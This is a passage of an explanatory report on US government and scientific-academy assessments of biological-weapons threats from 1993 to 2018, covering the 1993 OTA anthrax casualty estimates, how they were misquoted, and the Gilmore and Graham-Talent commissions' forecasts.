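# Government and scientific-academy assessments of biotechnology threats, 1993 to 2018

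## What these assessments are and what came before 1993

Between 1993 and 2018, official and scientific bodies, most of them American, published formal assessments of how someone might use biology as a weapon. The first, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), gave the US Congress casualty estimates. The last, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), ranked capabilities in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms or their parts to a design. Governments drew on such reports when deciding how much to spend on defence against deliberate disease and which research to restrict.

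All the assessors had few past attacks to study, whereas an insurer pricing fire cover can consult a long record of fires. Armed forces have only rarely used biological or chemical weapons, according to the World Health Organization's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004), and terrorists have seldom managed to use them either. Assessors therefore had to base their judgements on laboratory results, defectors' accounts, calculations and the opinions of specialists. Much of what follows is about how far those sources can be relied on.

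### What makes an assessment formal

In this report, a threat assessment is a formal judgement of who might cause harm, by what means, and how much a government should worry about it. The official glossary that the US Department of Homeland Security issued for its own risk analysts (DHS, 2010) defines the term more broadly, to include natural hazards as well as human ones. The judgement is formal mostly because of the procedure behind it. Someone with authority asks a question, and an identifiable body answers it under its own name, with some account of how it reached the answer.

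An intelligence estimate has those features too, but outsiders can seldom inspect it. The most authoritative American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, a monograph for the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, describes how the agencies pool everything they hold on a question, from the most sensitive secrets to open publications, and examine it together. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, as many as seventeen agencies and departments take part in the drafting. The result is a judgement about where things are probably heading, though one participant, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, insists that "Estimates are not predictions of the future." Readers without a clearance may see only a summary, or nothing, so they cannot trace a conclusion back to its evidence.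 However, intelligence bodies have also published unclassified forecasts, and several of those belong to this history.

A scientist who warns the public speaks on personal authority. The warning may be better informed than any committee's report, but nobody else sets its scope, and the scientist has no duty to compare the danger with others competing for the same money. A news report has a narrower job still. In June 1992, newspapers reported that Russia's president had admitted a military cause for an anthrax outbreak. This was important news, but nobody had asked the newspapers to assess how concerned the United States should be.

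### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Assessors usually split a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For deliberate harm, DHS defines threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, taking into account both intent and capability. In the DHS glossary, a group that wants to attack but lacks the means is an adversary but not yet a threat. Vulnerability is how exposed the target is, which analysts commonly express as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is how bad the result would be, in lives, money, disrupted work or psychological effect.

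A widely used formula, which appears in FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, multiplies the three:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Two bicycles show why a high score on one part does not settle the matter. Each is worth $200. The first stands unlocked outside a remote farmhouse, so anyone who tried to steal it would succeed. But suppose that the chance of a thief trying in a given year is one in a thousand. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1 × $200, or 20 cents a year. The second stands at a busy city station with a good lock. Thieves have an even chance of trying it during the year, and the lock defeats nine attempts in ten, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 × $200, or $10. The well-protected bicycle carries fifty times the risk of the unprotected one. (The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them.)

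The risk from germ weapons also depends on both the likelihood of an attack and its consequences. An estimate that an attack could kill a great many people does not show whether anyone has the wish and the skill to carry one out. The estimate is still useful, because an unlikely attack can be a serious risk if its consequences are large enough, but it does not measure the whole risk.

Multiplying the three factors also hides how adversaries adapt to defences. If a bicycle at a station gets a better lock, a thief may take the one beside it. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for cases where adversaries notice a defence and change their target, timing or method. An analyst then can't estimate the three factors separately, because a change in vulnerability alters the threat.

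### Who writes them

The bodies that wrote these assessments differ in who sets their questions and how much secret material they see. The Office of Technology Assessment was a research office that served Congress from the 1970s until 1995. The Senate Foreign Relations and Governmental Affairs committees asked for its 1993 study, and three other committees from the House and Senate endorsed the request. An outside panel advised the staff but was not asked to approve the text, for which the office took full responsibility. The office sold the report to the public, so its argument had to rest on publicly available material, whatever the staff may have learned in private.

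Appointed commissions form a looser category. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* summarises a 1972 law covering groups that a statute, the president or a federal agency sets up to obtain advice. Such commissions on national security often include former officials and legislators, and members with clearances can receive classified briefings. The commissions publish only what they are allowed to, so readers have to guess how much a stark conclusion depends on what was left out.

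Intelligence agencies have access to the most information. The National Intelligence Council, their senior forecasting body, had about 18 senior analysts and policy experts when Best (2011) described it for Congress in *The National Intelligence Council*. It works for the Director of National Intelligence and the White House's National Security Council, and Congress occasionally requests an estimate from it.

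Science academies work under nearly opposite conditions. The American ones are private institutions, the oldest chartered by Congress in 1863, and they answer questions for sponsors who pay for the work, as the Department of Defense did under contract for the 2018 ranking. Before anyone chooses a study committee, National Academies staff and the sponsor agree on a written "statement of task", which sets the questions, duration and cost, and which a governing committee must then approve. The sponsor therefore influences the questions but does not decide the conclusions.

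The usual product is a consensus study, a report in which a committee of experts appointed by an academy states conclusions that all its members accept. Outsiders review the draft, and the National Academies ask them whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The National Academies stated that none of the fifteen reviewers of the 2018 report had endorsed its conclusions or seen the final draft. Unanimity tends to make conclusions less precise, because a committee of thirteen, the size of the 2018 one, can agree on a phrase such as "high concern" more easily than on a number.

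Academy committees mostly work in the open. Under the rules in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), the US Environmental Protection Agency's reprint of the Academies' own procedures, the public may attend information-gathering meetings, with few exceptions. Congress made much of this openness a legal condition in 1997. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, explained that federal agencies may not use an academy committee's advice unless the public can see such things as the committee's appointments, the minutes of its closed meetings and the names of its outside reviewers. Committees can still use secret information, but if a report would disclose protected matters, the U.S. Code directs the academy to publish an abbreviated version without them.

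The last group is standing boards of expert advisers. The most important for this report is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse. The government gives the board its questions. Its members come mostly from science and public health, and they can receive classified briefings when a question requires it.

### The 1970 estimates and the 1972 treaty

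A predecessor to the assessments of the 1990s began in January 1969, when the Secretary-General of the United Nations asked the World Health Organization to help a group of experts preparing a report on chemical and biological weapons. WHO's director-general appointed consultants, including some from the Pugwash conferences of scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, two non-governmental bodies that studied the subject. The UN published its report that July. WHO's governing assembly then asked for the work to continue, and the expanded version appeared in 1970 as *Health aspects of chemical and biological weapons*.

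The best-known pages of the World Health Organization's 1970 report estimated how many people would die or fall ill in a hypothetical attack on a city. The consultants had no such event to study, so they assumed a successful attack and calculated the casualties. Their figures therefore describe consequence, not the likelihood that someone would attempt an attack or succeed. Later writers quoted the figures for decades. The 2004 revision of the report placed deliberate disease on a spectrum, from a slight addition to a country's ordinary burden of infection to an event that no health service could manage, which is the end the 1970 calculations concern. Where a given danger falls depends on the agent, how someone uses it, and the health and preparedness of the population.

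A small circle of people did this work. The American biologists Joshua Lederberg and Matthew Meselson contributed to the 1970 report, served on the advisory panel for the 1993 congressional study, and contributed to WHO's 2004 revision. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no contributors in common.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the disarmament conference in Geneva decided to deal with them first and leave chemical weapons for later. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, no other treaty banned an entire class of weapons of mass destruction for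 more than twenty years. By 1993 the convention had 125 parties.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not provide for inspectors. After the discoveries of the early 1990s, its members set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol, but the negotiations stopped in 2001. In 2004 the World Health Organization reported that biological weapons still had no equivalent of the organization that monitors compliance with the chemical weapons ban.

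Inspection would be hard in any case, because whether work is allowed under the treaty depends on its purpose. Governments may work with dangerous microbes for vaccines, treatment and protection, but the same knowledge and equipment can be used for hostile purposes. The National Academies call this the "dual-use dilemma". Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also be misused to cause harm. The United States has responded in part by regulating the possession and use of listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Such lists cover organisms already recognised as dangerous, and the 2018 committee judged that they would not be enough once people could engineer new ones.

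### The Soviet programme

The treaty's worst failure was already under way when it took effect. In 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed scores of people in the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials blamed natural causes. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1980 that the cause was military, a claim some allied governments criticised. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the epidemic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992), the analysts saw his admission as their final vindication.

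By then the West had an inside source. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation behind much of the work, defected in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in the autumn of 1992. That September a Russian deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, told a news conference that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that the offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The violation had therefore lasted throughout the convention's first seventeen years.

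American officials said at the time that they believed Yeltsin's government meant to comply. But *Biological Weapons*, a later article in the French journal *Politique étrangère* on the lessons of the Soviet case, records that Yeltsin also admitted he had not succeeded in closing the programmes down.

Even with defectors and a confession, the record of the Soviet program is incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reviews a 900-page study that could not establish why Moscow wanted the weapons, or whether it meant them for the United States, China or Europe. Capability is better documented. For example, the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering germ weapons by the SS-18, an intercontinental missile. The official definition of threat combines capability with intent, and twenty years after the disclosure,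 historians knew much about Soviet capability but little about intent.

### Evidence, and the chance to check it

Two questions therefore run through the whole series. What did each body count as evidence, and could anyone check its judgement later?

Some assessments are eventually checked. The 1980 judgement about the Urals was confirmed twelve years later. The American assessments of 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction proved faulty once inspectors could search the country, and the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* cites them as a warning to Congress about analytic rigour. In both cases the analysts had made a claim about what one government had done or possessed, which could be checked once somebody gained access to the facts.

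Most of the assessments between 1993 and 2018 concern what a terrorist group might manage or what a new technique might make possible, which is harder to determine. DHS illustrates subjective probability, a number that expresses a degree of belief, with the example of analysts who put the chance of an attack within five years at 10 percent. If five years pass without an attack, that is consistent with their estimate, but it would also be consistent with a true figure of 1 percent or 30 percent. The warning may even have prompted precautions that prevented an attack. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities by counting how often it rained when they said 10 percent, but nobody has thousands of bioterrorism forecasts with known outcomes, as they do for weather.

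Later readers can check an assessment only in limited ways. If it states its assumptions, they can redo the calculations with better ones. If it names a technical obstacle, they can find out whether that obstacle has been overcome, and if it gives a date for a prediction, they can see whether the prediction came true by then. An assessment that includes none of these may still be right, but readers won't be able to tell.

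## The 1993 congressional estimates of mass casualties

In August 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) compared how many people nuclear, chemical and biological weapons might kill in a city. Its highest estimate for anthrax was three million deaths from one attack. Congress closed OTA two years later, but doctors, journalists and student debaters continued to quote the figure, sometimes without the assumptions behind it. OTA had printed the main assumptions beside the figure, so readers can recalculate it and see how much it depends on them.

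### The office and its two reports

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after a decade of complaints that lawmakers had to take the executive branch's technical claims on trust. One representative told the House that the agencies' expertise left members "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The founding law put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Staff could begin an assessment only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director decided to start one after consulting the board. Staff set out options and left the choice to Congress. Two Senate committees requested the weapons study, with the endorsement of the House committees on foreign affairs and intelligence and the Senate banking committee.

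The August report is mostly about governments. It covers what the three kinds of weapon do, which countries might be acquiring them, and what the United States could do about it. The Office of Technology Assessment used public sources to count 14 countries widely believed to have such weapons or to be pursuing them. The government put the number at more than 25. The staff suggested that some of the additional countries might be seeking only missiles or other means of delivery, and that the rest might be countries that US intelligence suspected but public sources had not yet named. They warned that their list was not authoritative. They also advised against counting every country able to start a programme, because many more had the means than were trying. Most of the countries that worried them were in the Middle East, in South Asia or on the Korean peninsula, and they thought the greatest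 danger was to those countries' neighbours.

The report mentions terrorists only in passing. The foreword mentions that "even subnational groups" might gain the power to kill on a large scale, and the text occasionally refers to what a terrorist could do, but none of the chapter headings concerns terrorists. Even so, people later quoted the casualty figures mainly in discussions of terrorism.

In December 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment published a companion volume, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, on what a country would need to build the weapons and how likely outsiders were to notice. The agency judged nuclear weapons the hardest and most expensive to develop, chiefly because nuclear materials are difficult to produce and tightly controlled. Most of the equipment for chemical and biological weapons also had civilian uses, which made those programmes much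 harder to monitor. The agency concluded that export controls could close off the easiest routes to a weapon but could not stop general technical knowledge from spreading. The first volume dealt largely with the consequences of an attack, and neither volume estimated the probability of one.

### How the calculation worked

The comparison fills two pages of diagrams. For each chemical or biological weapon, the staff used a computer-style model of how the material would spread to estimate a *lethal area*, the ground on which at least half of the unprotected people would receive a fatal dose. Some people inside that boundary would survive, and some outside it would die. The staff reasoned that the two groups would be about equal in size, so they could treat everyone inside as dead and everyone outside as alive. They then needed only a population density:

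Deaths ≈ lethal area × people per square kilometre

The 1993 estimates were based on a population density of between 3,000 and 10,000 people per square kilometre. In one of the three anthrax cases, the lethal area was 140 square kilometres, which gives 420,000 deaths at the lower density and 1.4 million at the higher.

The three anthrax cases differ only in the weather. The table compares them with the estimate for a hydrogen bomb. OTA's rounded death figures imply areas of 46, 300 and 190 square kilometres.

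| Case | Lethal area (km²) | Deaths at 3,000 people per km² | Deaths at 10,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, least deadly weather | about 46 | 130,000 | 460,000 |
| Anthrax, middle case | 140 | 420,000 | 1.4 million |
| Anthrax, deadliest weather | about 300 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Hydrogen bomb | about 190 | 570,000 | 1.9 million |

The full range for anthrax, 130,000 to 3 million deaths, combines three separate ranges, one for each kind of weather. The highest figure is about 23 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from the weather, which changes the affected area about sixfold, and the rest from population density, which varies a little over threefold. For a nerve agent in the same three kinds of weather, the estimates ran from 300 to 8,000 deaths.

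Later writers preferred to compare anthrax with the hydrogen bomb. In the table, at any given population density, anthrax kills more people than the bomb in one of the three cases and fewer in the other two. The staff also measured the bomb's lethal area differently, by where the blast would flatten wooden or unreinforced brick houses rather than by dose.

The method's estimates for nuclear weapons roughly agree with other evidence. For a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, the method gives 23,000 to 80,000 deaths, and the report puts the actual toll there at about 68,000. An earlier OTA study estimated that a one-megaton hydrogen bomb over Detroit would kill 470,000 people, somewhat below the 1993 range, possibly because Detroit was less crowded than the assumed city or because the earlier study counted deaths differently. The anthrax estimates could not be checked in this way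 because there had been no comparable biological event.

### The office's caveats, and what the figure leaves out

OTA described the diagrams as rough estimates that rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions" and were useful for comparing one type of weapon with another. In the caption, the staff added that in ideal conditions an attack could kill more people than the diagrams showed, and in worse conditions "many fewer", so 130,000 was not a minimum. The calculation also assumed that the attackers' equipment worked with high efficiency and that the people below had no protection. Elsewhere in the chapter, the staff noted that warning, shelter, masks and early medical treatment could reduce deaths. They thought civil defence would be considerably easier against chemical and biological weapons than against nuclear ones if the warning came in time.

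The figure is the consequence term in the risk formula. The staff assumed that someone wanted to carry out the attack, had the means and succeeded, much as the World Health Organization's consultants had in 1970. They discussed likelihood separately and without numbers. They observed that armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly, while biological weapons had not played a prominent part in war despite seeming easy to make. If the past was any guide, chemical weapons were "considerably more likely" to be used than nuclear or biological ones. The staff found it hard to think of plausible ways the countries then under suspicion would threaten American territory, but added that a state that badly wanted to destroy a US city could probably do so.

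The casualty estimates leave out the probability of an attack. Suppose, to use invented probabilities, that two analysts both accept a toll of one million deaths, but one puts the chance of such an attack in a given year at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million. The first then expects an average of a thousand deaths a year and the second expects one, a thousandfold difference. OTA's whole range, from best weather to worst, spans a factor of 23. A reader who knew the exact toll but not the probability would still know almost nothing about the risk, and later assessors spent much effort trying to estimate the probabilities.

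### How the figure travelled

Five later texts show how people used the estimate. *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1999, is a consensus statement on treating victims. Wilson wrote *Biological Terrorism* for a science magazine in autumn 2001, soon after letters containing anthrax had killed people in the United States. The University of Vermont compiled a debate handbook in 2002 that gave students quotations to use in arguments. *Anthrax Biological Weapons* is an undated book chapter for general readers, and *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* is a fact sheet from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington.

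| Text | Deaths given | Verb | Comparison with a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | three ranges, from 130,000 to 3 million | "could" | more deaths in one case of three |
| *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon* | 130,000 to 3 million | "could" | "matching or exceeding" |
| Wilson | 130,000 to 3 million | "could" | at least matching |
| University of Vermont | 1 to 3 million | "could" | none beside the figure |
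| *Anthrax Biological Weapons* | 1 to 3 million | "would" | none beside the figure |
| Heritage Foundation | no number | "could" | more deaths |

OTA did estimate one to three million deaths, but only for the deadliest of its three weather cases. The Vermont handbook keeps a few words about the conditions of the attack, so a careful student could tell that the number was conditional. The book chapter omits the conditions. In the chapter, OTA "found" that an attack on Washington "would cause" between one and three million deaths, which presents an assumption as a finding and raises the lowest estimate almost eightfold.

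Even the two texts that kept the full range did not explain that its ends describe different weather and population densities. A reader who sees "between 130,000 and 3 million" will probably take it for uncertainty about a single event. Both texts also set the estimate in Washington, although the staff had multiplied by an assumed density rather than a count of Washington's residents. Both said that anthrax would at least match a hydrogen bomb, which is wrong for two of the three cases.

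The Heritage Foundation's fact sheet gives only the comparison with the bomb, which may come from OTA or from some intermediate text. Unlike a numerical range, the phrase "more deaths than a hydrogen bomb" does not prompt readers to ask what the estimate depends on.

Defense Secretary William Cohen made a looser claim in 1997, when he held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington, as the Los Angeles Times (2000) recalled. He does not appear from that account to have been quoting OTA. He gave no range and stated no assumptions about the weather or whether the attackers' equipment would work.

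Five texts are too few to establish which version was more common, and they don't show a steady decline from accurate to inaccurate, since two of them are undated. The two that kept the full range were written for doctors and for scientists. Wilson also reported a doubt from Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in biological arms control who had reviewed OTA's December volume. He told her that such attacks demand expertise, organisation, time, money and trial and error. His point concerned tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, which OTA had set aside by assuming a highly efficient attack. That was a reasonable simplification for comparing the weapons that governments might build, but for a small group of terrorists it ignores the step on which they seemed most likely to fail.

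### The closure of the office

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, according to its farewell publication, *The OTA Legacy*. The new Republican majority in Congress wanted to shrink the federal government and chose to start with Congress's own institutions. Closing OTA saved $22 million a year and eliminated about 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the cost-cutting "largely symbolic".

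Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work but conceded that it had done a good job. Others complained that its studies took too long, sometimes 18 months or more, and came out after Congress had voted. Some Republicans also thought it biased, an accusation dating back to its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile-defence plan in the 1980s. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation praised the office's independence and quality control but accused some of its staff of putting efforts to discredit missile defence ahead of balanced analysis.

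Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to save the office's work by moving most of the money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service. His proposal would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. It did not become law.

The agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work doubted that they could. Charles Bowsher, head of the General Accounting Office, told the Los Angeles Times that his staff lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports, and he was cutting staff at the time. An official at the Congressional Research Service said her agency could not duplicate the work either. OTA had spent months on a single technical subject, whereas the General Accounting Office mainly reviewed existing programmes and the research service answered members' questions quickly.

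Congress also lost OTA's advice, which gave members the options with the arguments for and against each. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought many members preferred this to the approach of the National Academies, which usually try to bring experts to agreement on what Congress should do. OTA could also no longer update its estimate of casualties from biological weapons, the best known of such estimates, or correct those who misquoted it.

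The General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, began to take on the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 2002. It had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, when it created a dedicated unit with 49 analysts. OTA had published about 750 studies and papers in just over two decades. Congress never repealed the law that established OTA. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final spending act left the money out.

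## Commissions on terrorism and biodefense, 1999 to 2015

Six months before the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. A month later, a bombing in Oklahoma City killed 168. OTA's 1993 study had mostly concerned hostile governments, but after these attacks federal officials worried about terrorists as well, and funding increased. The Department of Health and Human Services had $7 million for its bioterrorism work in 1996, and the president asked Congress for $230 million for 2000.

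Between 1999 and 2015, three bodies made up largely of current and former public officials assessed whether the United States was preparing sensibly. Congress created the first two, and the third was a private initiative.

### The Gilmore Commission's case against planning for the worst

In October 1998 Congress ordered an advisory panel on how the United States would respond to terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The panel became known as the Gilmore Commission, after its chairman, Governor James Gilmore of Virginia. Congress wanted to know whether federal training and money were helping local emergency services, and what was missing. The Defense Department hired RAND, a research institute, to establish and support the panel, according to RAND's *Gilmore Commission*.

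Many of the 17 members would have had to respond to an attack themselves. They included a commander from the New York fire department, a Missouri police chief, several state emergency managers and Iowa's state epidemiologist. Others came from national security, including a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Gilmore Commission's mandate concerned response, but its members decided they had to understand the threat first. At their first two working meetings, in June and September 1999, they heard eight formal briefings, four of them classified, including one from the CIA on international terrorists' use of chemical and biological weapons. Three members described what an attack would mean for fire crews, ambulances and a city government. RAND staff supplied the research that fills most of the commission's *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999). The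 footnotes document this research, but readers cannot tell how much the classified briefings shaped the conclusions.

Many officials at the time said that a terrorist attack with unconventional weapons was inevitable. The panel thought they were failing to distinguish a catastrophic attack from a small one, which it considered likelier. In support, it first cited RAND's chronology of international terrorism, which listed more than 9,000 incidents since 1968. Fewer than 100 showed any sign that terrorists had plotted or tried to use chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or to obtain a nuclear one. Terrorists seemed to prefer guns and bombs, which they knew would work.

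The panel gave a chapter to Aum Shinrikyo, the obvious counterexample. The sect had money, scientists and good equipment, and from 1990 it also tried to make biological weapons, but its attempts to kill people with them failed. The panel blamed both the difficulty of the work and the sect itself, whose paranoid leader and isolated scientists made poor judgements. It suspected that the groups most attracted to biological weapons might generally be the least able to run a complex scientific programme. No one had copied the Tokyo attack in the four years since, although terrorists had quickly imitated earlier innovations such as airline hijacking.

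The panel argued that federal programmes rested on an unstated and mistaken assumption that a country ready for the worst case would be ready for anything smaller. In a catastrophe the federal government takes on major responsibilities, but in an attack with dozens of victims the local fire, ambulance and hospital services do nearly everything, and the first minutes and hours matter most. A government that had spent its money preparing for a catastrophe might therefore fail the victims of a smaller attack. The panel added that a small attack with an unusual weapon could spread fear out of all proportion to its casualties, which might be all the attackers wanted.

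The argument has two weak points. RAND's count covered international terrorism, so it was an imperfect guide to domestic attacks, which the panel also studied. And low frequency alone is not enough to decide how much to spend on preparing for an event whose consequences could be enormous. The panel recognized this. It asked for more attention to smaller, more likely attacks "not at the expense of, but in addition to" the catastrophic ones, and warned that new discoveries could remove the technical obstacles. It did not say how to divide a limited budget between the two.

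### After the anthrax letters

Two attacks in the autumn of 2001 tested the first report's predictions. On 11 September, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, among them Ray Downey, the panel's member from the New York fire department. The panel had been right that terrorists would keep to conventional means, but badly wrong in thinking it more probable that they would remain "essentially content" with the limited killing power of guns and bombs. The anthrax letters that followed, which killed five people and spread alarm across the country, were much closer to what the panel had expected.

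The Gilmore Commission's support for public health measures against terrorism predated the anthrax letters. According to its *Advance Executive Summary, Third Annual Report to the President and The Congress* (2001), the members agreed their third set of recommendations on 27 and 28 August, before both the September 11 attacks and the letters. The recommendations included full funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to carry out its plan for biological and chemical terrorism, to link laboratories that could identify dangerous microbes quickly, and to build an alert network for health officials. The members met again on 24 September, reaffirmed the recommendations, and published them early.

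The Gilmore Commission's *Fourth Annual Report to the President and the Congress* (2002) revisited the commission's 1999 threat assessment because of the 2001 attacks and made broader health proposals than before. Gilmore's covering letter warned that the danger to the country was increasing. A long chapter on medicine covered hospitals, drug supplies, spare capacity for a surge of patients and smallpox vaccine policy. The members also wanted intelligence officers to learn some medicine. Patricia Quinlisk, the Iowa epidemiologist, said that intelligence agencies had to "expand their mindset into the medical and health arena", as Government Executive's *Panel says government should increase anti-bioterrorism efforts* (2002) reported.

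In his letter, Gilmore also proposed a way around the budget problem of 1999. He wrote that spending on preparation for all hazards together would improve public health and the response to natural disasters. A hospital that can absorb a sudden wave of patients is useful after a small attack, a large one or an influenza epidemic, so planners don't have to know which will come. The argument is weaker for measures such as a stockpile of anthrax vaccine, which would not help in an influenza epidemic.

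By December 2002 the panel counted 64 of its 79 recommendations as adopted "in whole or in major part". The main one was for a national strategy, and the president had released the first National Strategy for Homeland Security that July. SourceWatch's *Gilmore Commission*, a wiki page, gives a final tally of 146 out of 164. The government moved in the direction the panel wanted, but these figures do not establish that the panel caused the change, since many others were pressing for the same things after September 2001.

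The fifth and last report, in December 2003, was less positive. According to Nextgov's *Panel frets over homeland security* (2003), the panel said that momentum towards a comprehensive strategy seemed to have weakened and that agencies were not setting priorities for scarce resources.

### The Graham-Talent forecast and the failing grade

Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism in a 2007 law that carried out proposals of the 9/11 Commission. Former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, served as chairman and vice-chairman. The other seven members had careers in diplomacy, politics, government and security studies. Unlike the Gilmore panel, which had included physicians and fire officers, the commission had no members from medicine or biology.

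The commissioners gathered evidence mainly by talking to people, including counterterrorism and intelligence officials in the United States and abroad. On 20 September 2008 they were in Kuwait City, waiting for a flight to Pakistan, when they learned that a bomb had wrecked the Islamabad hotel where they were about to stay. They opened their report with the story. (The weapon was an ordinary explosive, the kind that the Gilmore panel had expected terrorists to go on using.)

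In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism published *World at Risk*. The commissioners believed that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. They based the forecast on their shared judgement of what they had heard and read, not on a calculation like the one the Department of Homeland Security was making in its own bioterrorism risk model, so nobody could rework it with different assumptions.

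According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the forecast drew more attention and criticism than the commission's recommendations. *Scientists Urge Balanced Approach in Response to Government Report*, published by the Scientists Working Group on Biological and Chemical Weapons in January 2010, argued that the commission had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism and that the government should build public health services that could handle any infectious disease. Gilmore had made a similar argument in 2002. People who disagreed sharply about the threat could therefore still agree on much of the spending.

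Congress had given the commission an extra year to press for its 13 recommendations, and the scientists were replying to its work from that year. On 26 January 2010 the commission published a report card on the government's progress. UPI (2010) counted 17 grades, including three Fs, one of them for the ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. The commission gave that F because no national plan coordinated federal, state and local efforts after such an attack, and because the country lacked the technical and operational means to respond, according to *US flunks on ability to blunt bio attack* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The commission also thought that the Obama administration had shown far more urgency about nuclear terrorism than about biological threats.

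An F of this kind measures how well a government has carried out one recommendation. It bears on how vulnerable the country is to an attack and how severe the consequences could be, but not on whether anyone is planning one. The commission's own language did little to keep readers from mistaking the grade for a sign of imminent danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) objected that the commission was again presenting a world-changing bioterrorist attack as highly likely.

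The commission officially ended in February 2010. A bill to put its proposals into law got a hearing that year but did not pass. Graham and Talent then chaired a private centre, which issued its own 73-page report card in 2011, again with many Ds and Fs. CIDRAP's *Biodefense report card says US still unprepared* notes that the centre asked readers not to average the grades.

### What happened by the end of 2013

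The deadline passed without a terrorist attack that killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon. Whether the forecast failed outright depends a little on definitions. In April 2013 someone posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died. That month in Boston, two brothers killed three people with home-made bombs, and prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction. In August a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but the United States and its allies held the Syrian government responsible, which would make it an act of war by a state.

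The Boston charge was possible because one federal statute counts bombs and grenades as weapons of mass destruction, a definition the Gilmore panel had complained about in 1999. Terrorists set off bombs every year, so the forecast would have been trivially true under that definition. The commissioners plainly meant something much worse, and the event they predicted did not occur under any nontrivial reading of the forecast.

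The commission could defend its forecast by noting that it had predicted an attack only if the world failed to act urgently. That defence has some force for nuclear weapons, where the commission itself saw urgency. It is weak for biological weapons, because the commission gave the United States a failing grade a year into the forecast period, and its chairmen's private centre was still giving failing grades the year after that.

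Even so, one missed forecast does not refute a probability. Anyone who says "more likely than not" and means 60 percent expects to be wrong four times in ten. The quiet years do count as evidence, and it is possible to work out roughly how much. Suppose that in 2008 a reader had been torn between the commission, taken to mean 60 percent, and a sceptic who put the chance at 5 percent, and thought each equally likely to be right. (The sceptic's figure and the even split are invented.) If the commission was right, five quiet years had a 40 percent chance of happening. If the sceptic was right, they had a 95 percent chance. The reader should now weigh the two views in the proportion 40 to 95:

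40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

The reader's confidence in the commission should therefore fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent, which is far from a refutation. If the commission had made five separate forecasts like this one and all had failed, the same calculation would reduce that confidence to about 1 percent. A single short-lived commission never makes enough forecasts for such a record, so readers would have to collect dated forecasts from several bodies, such as the National Intelligence Council's forecasts for 2020.

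The commission nevertheless deserves some credit for giving a date. Most warnings about bioterrorism in these years had no deadline, so years without an attack could not have counted as evidence against them.

### The Blue Ribbon panel and divided leadership

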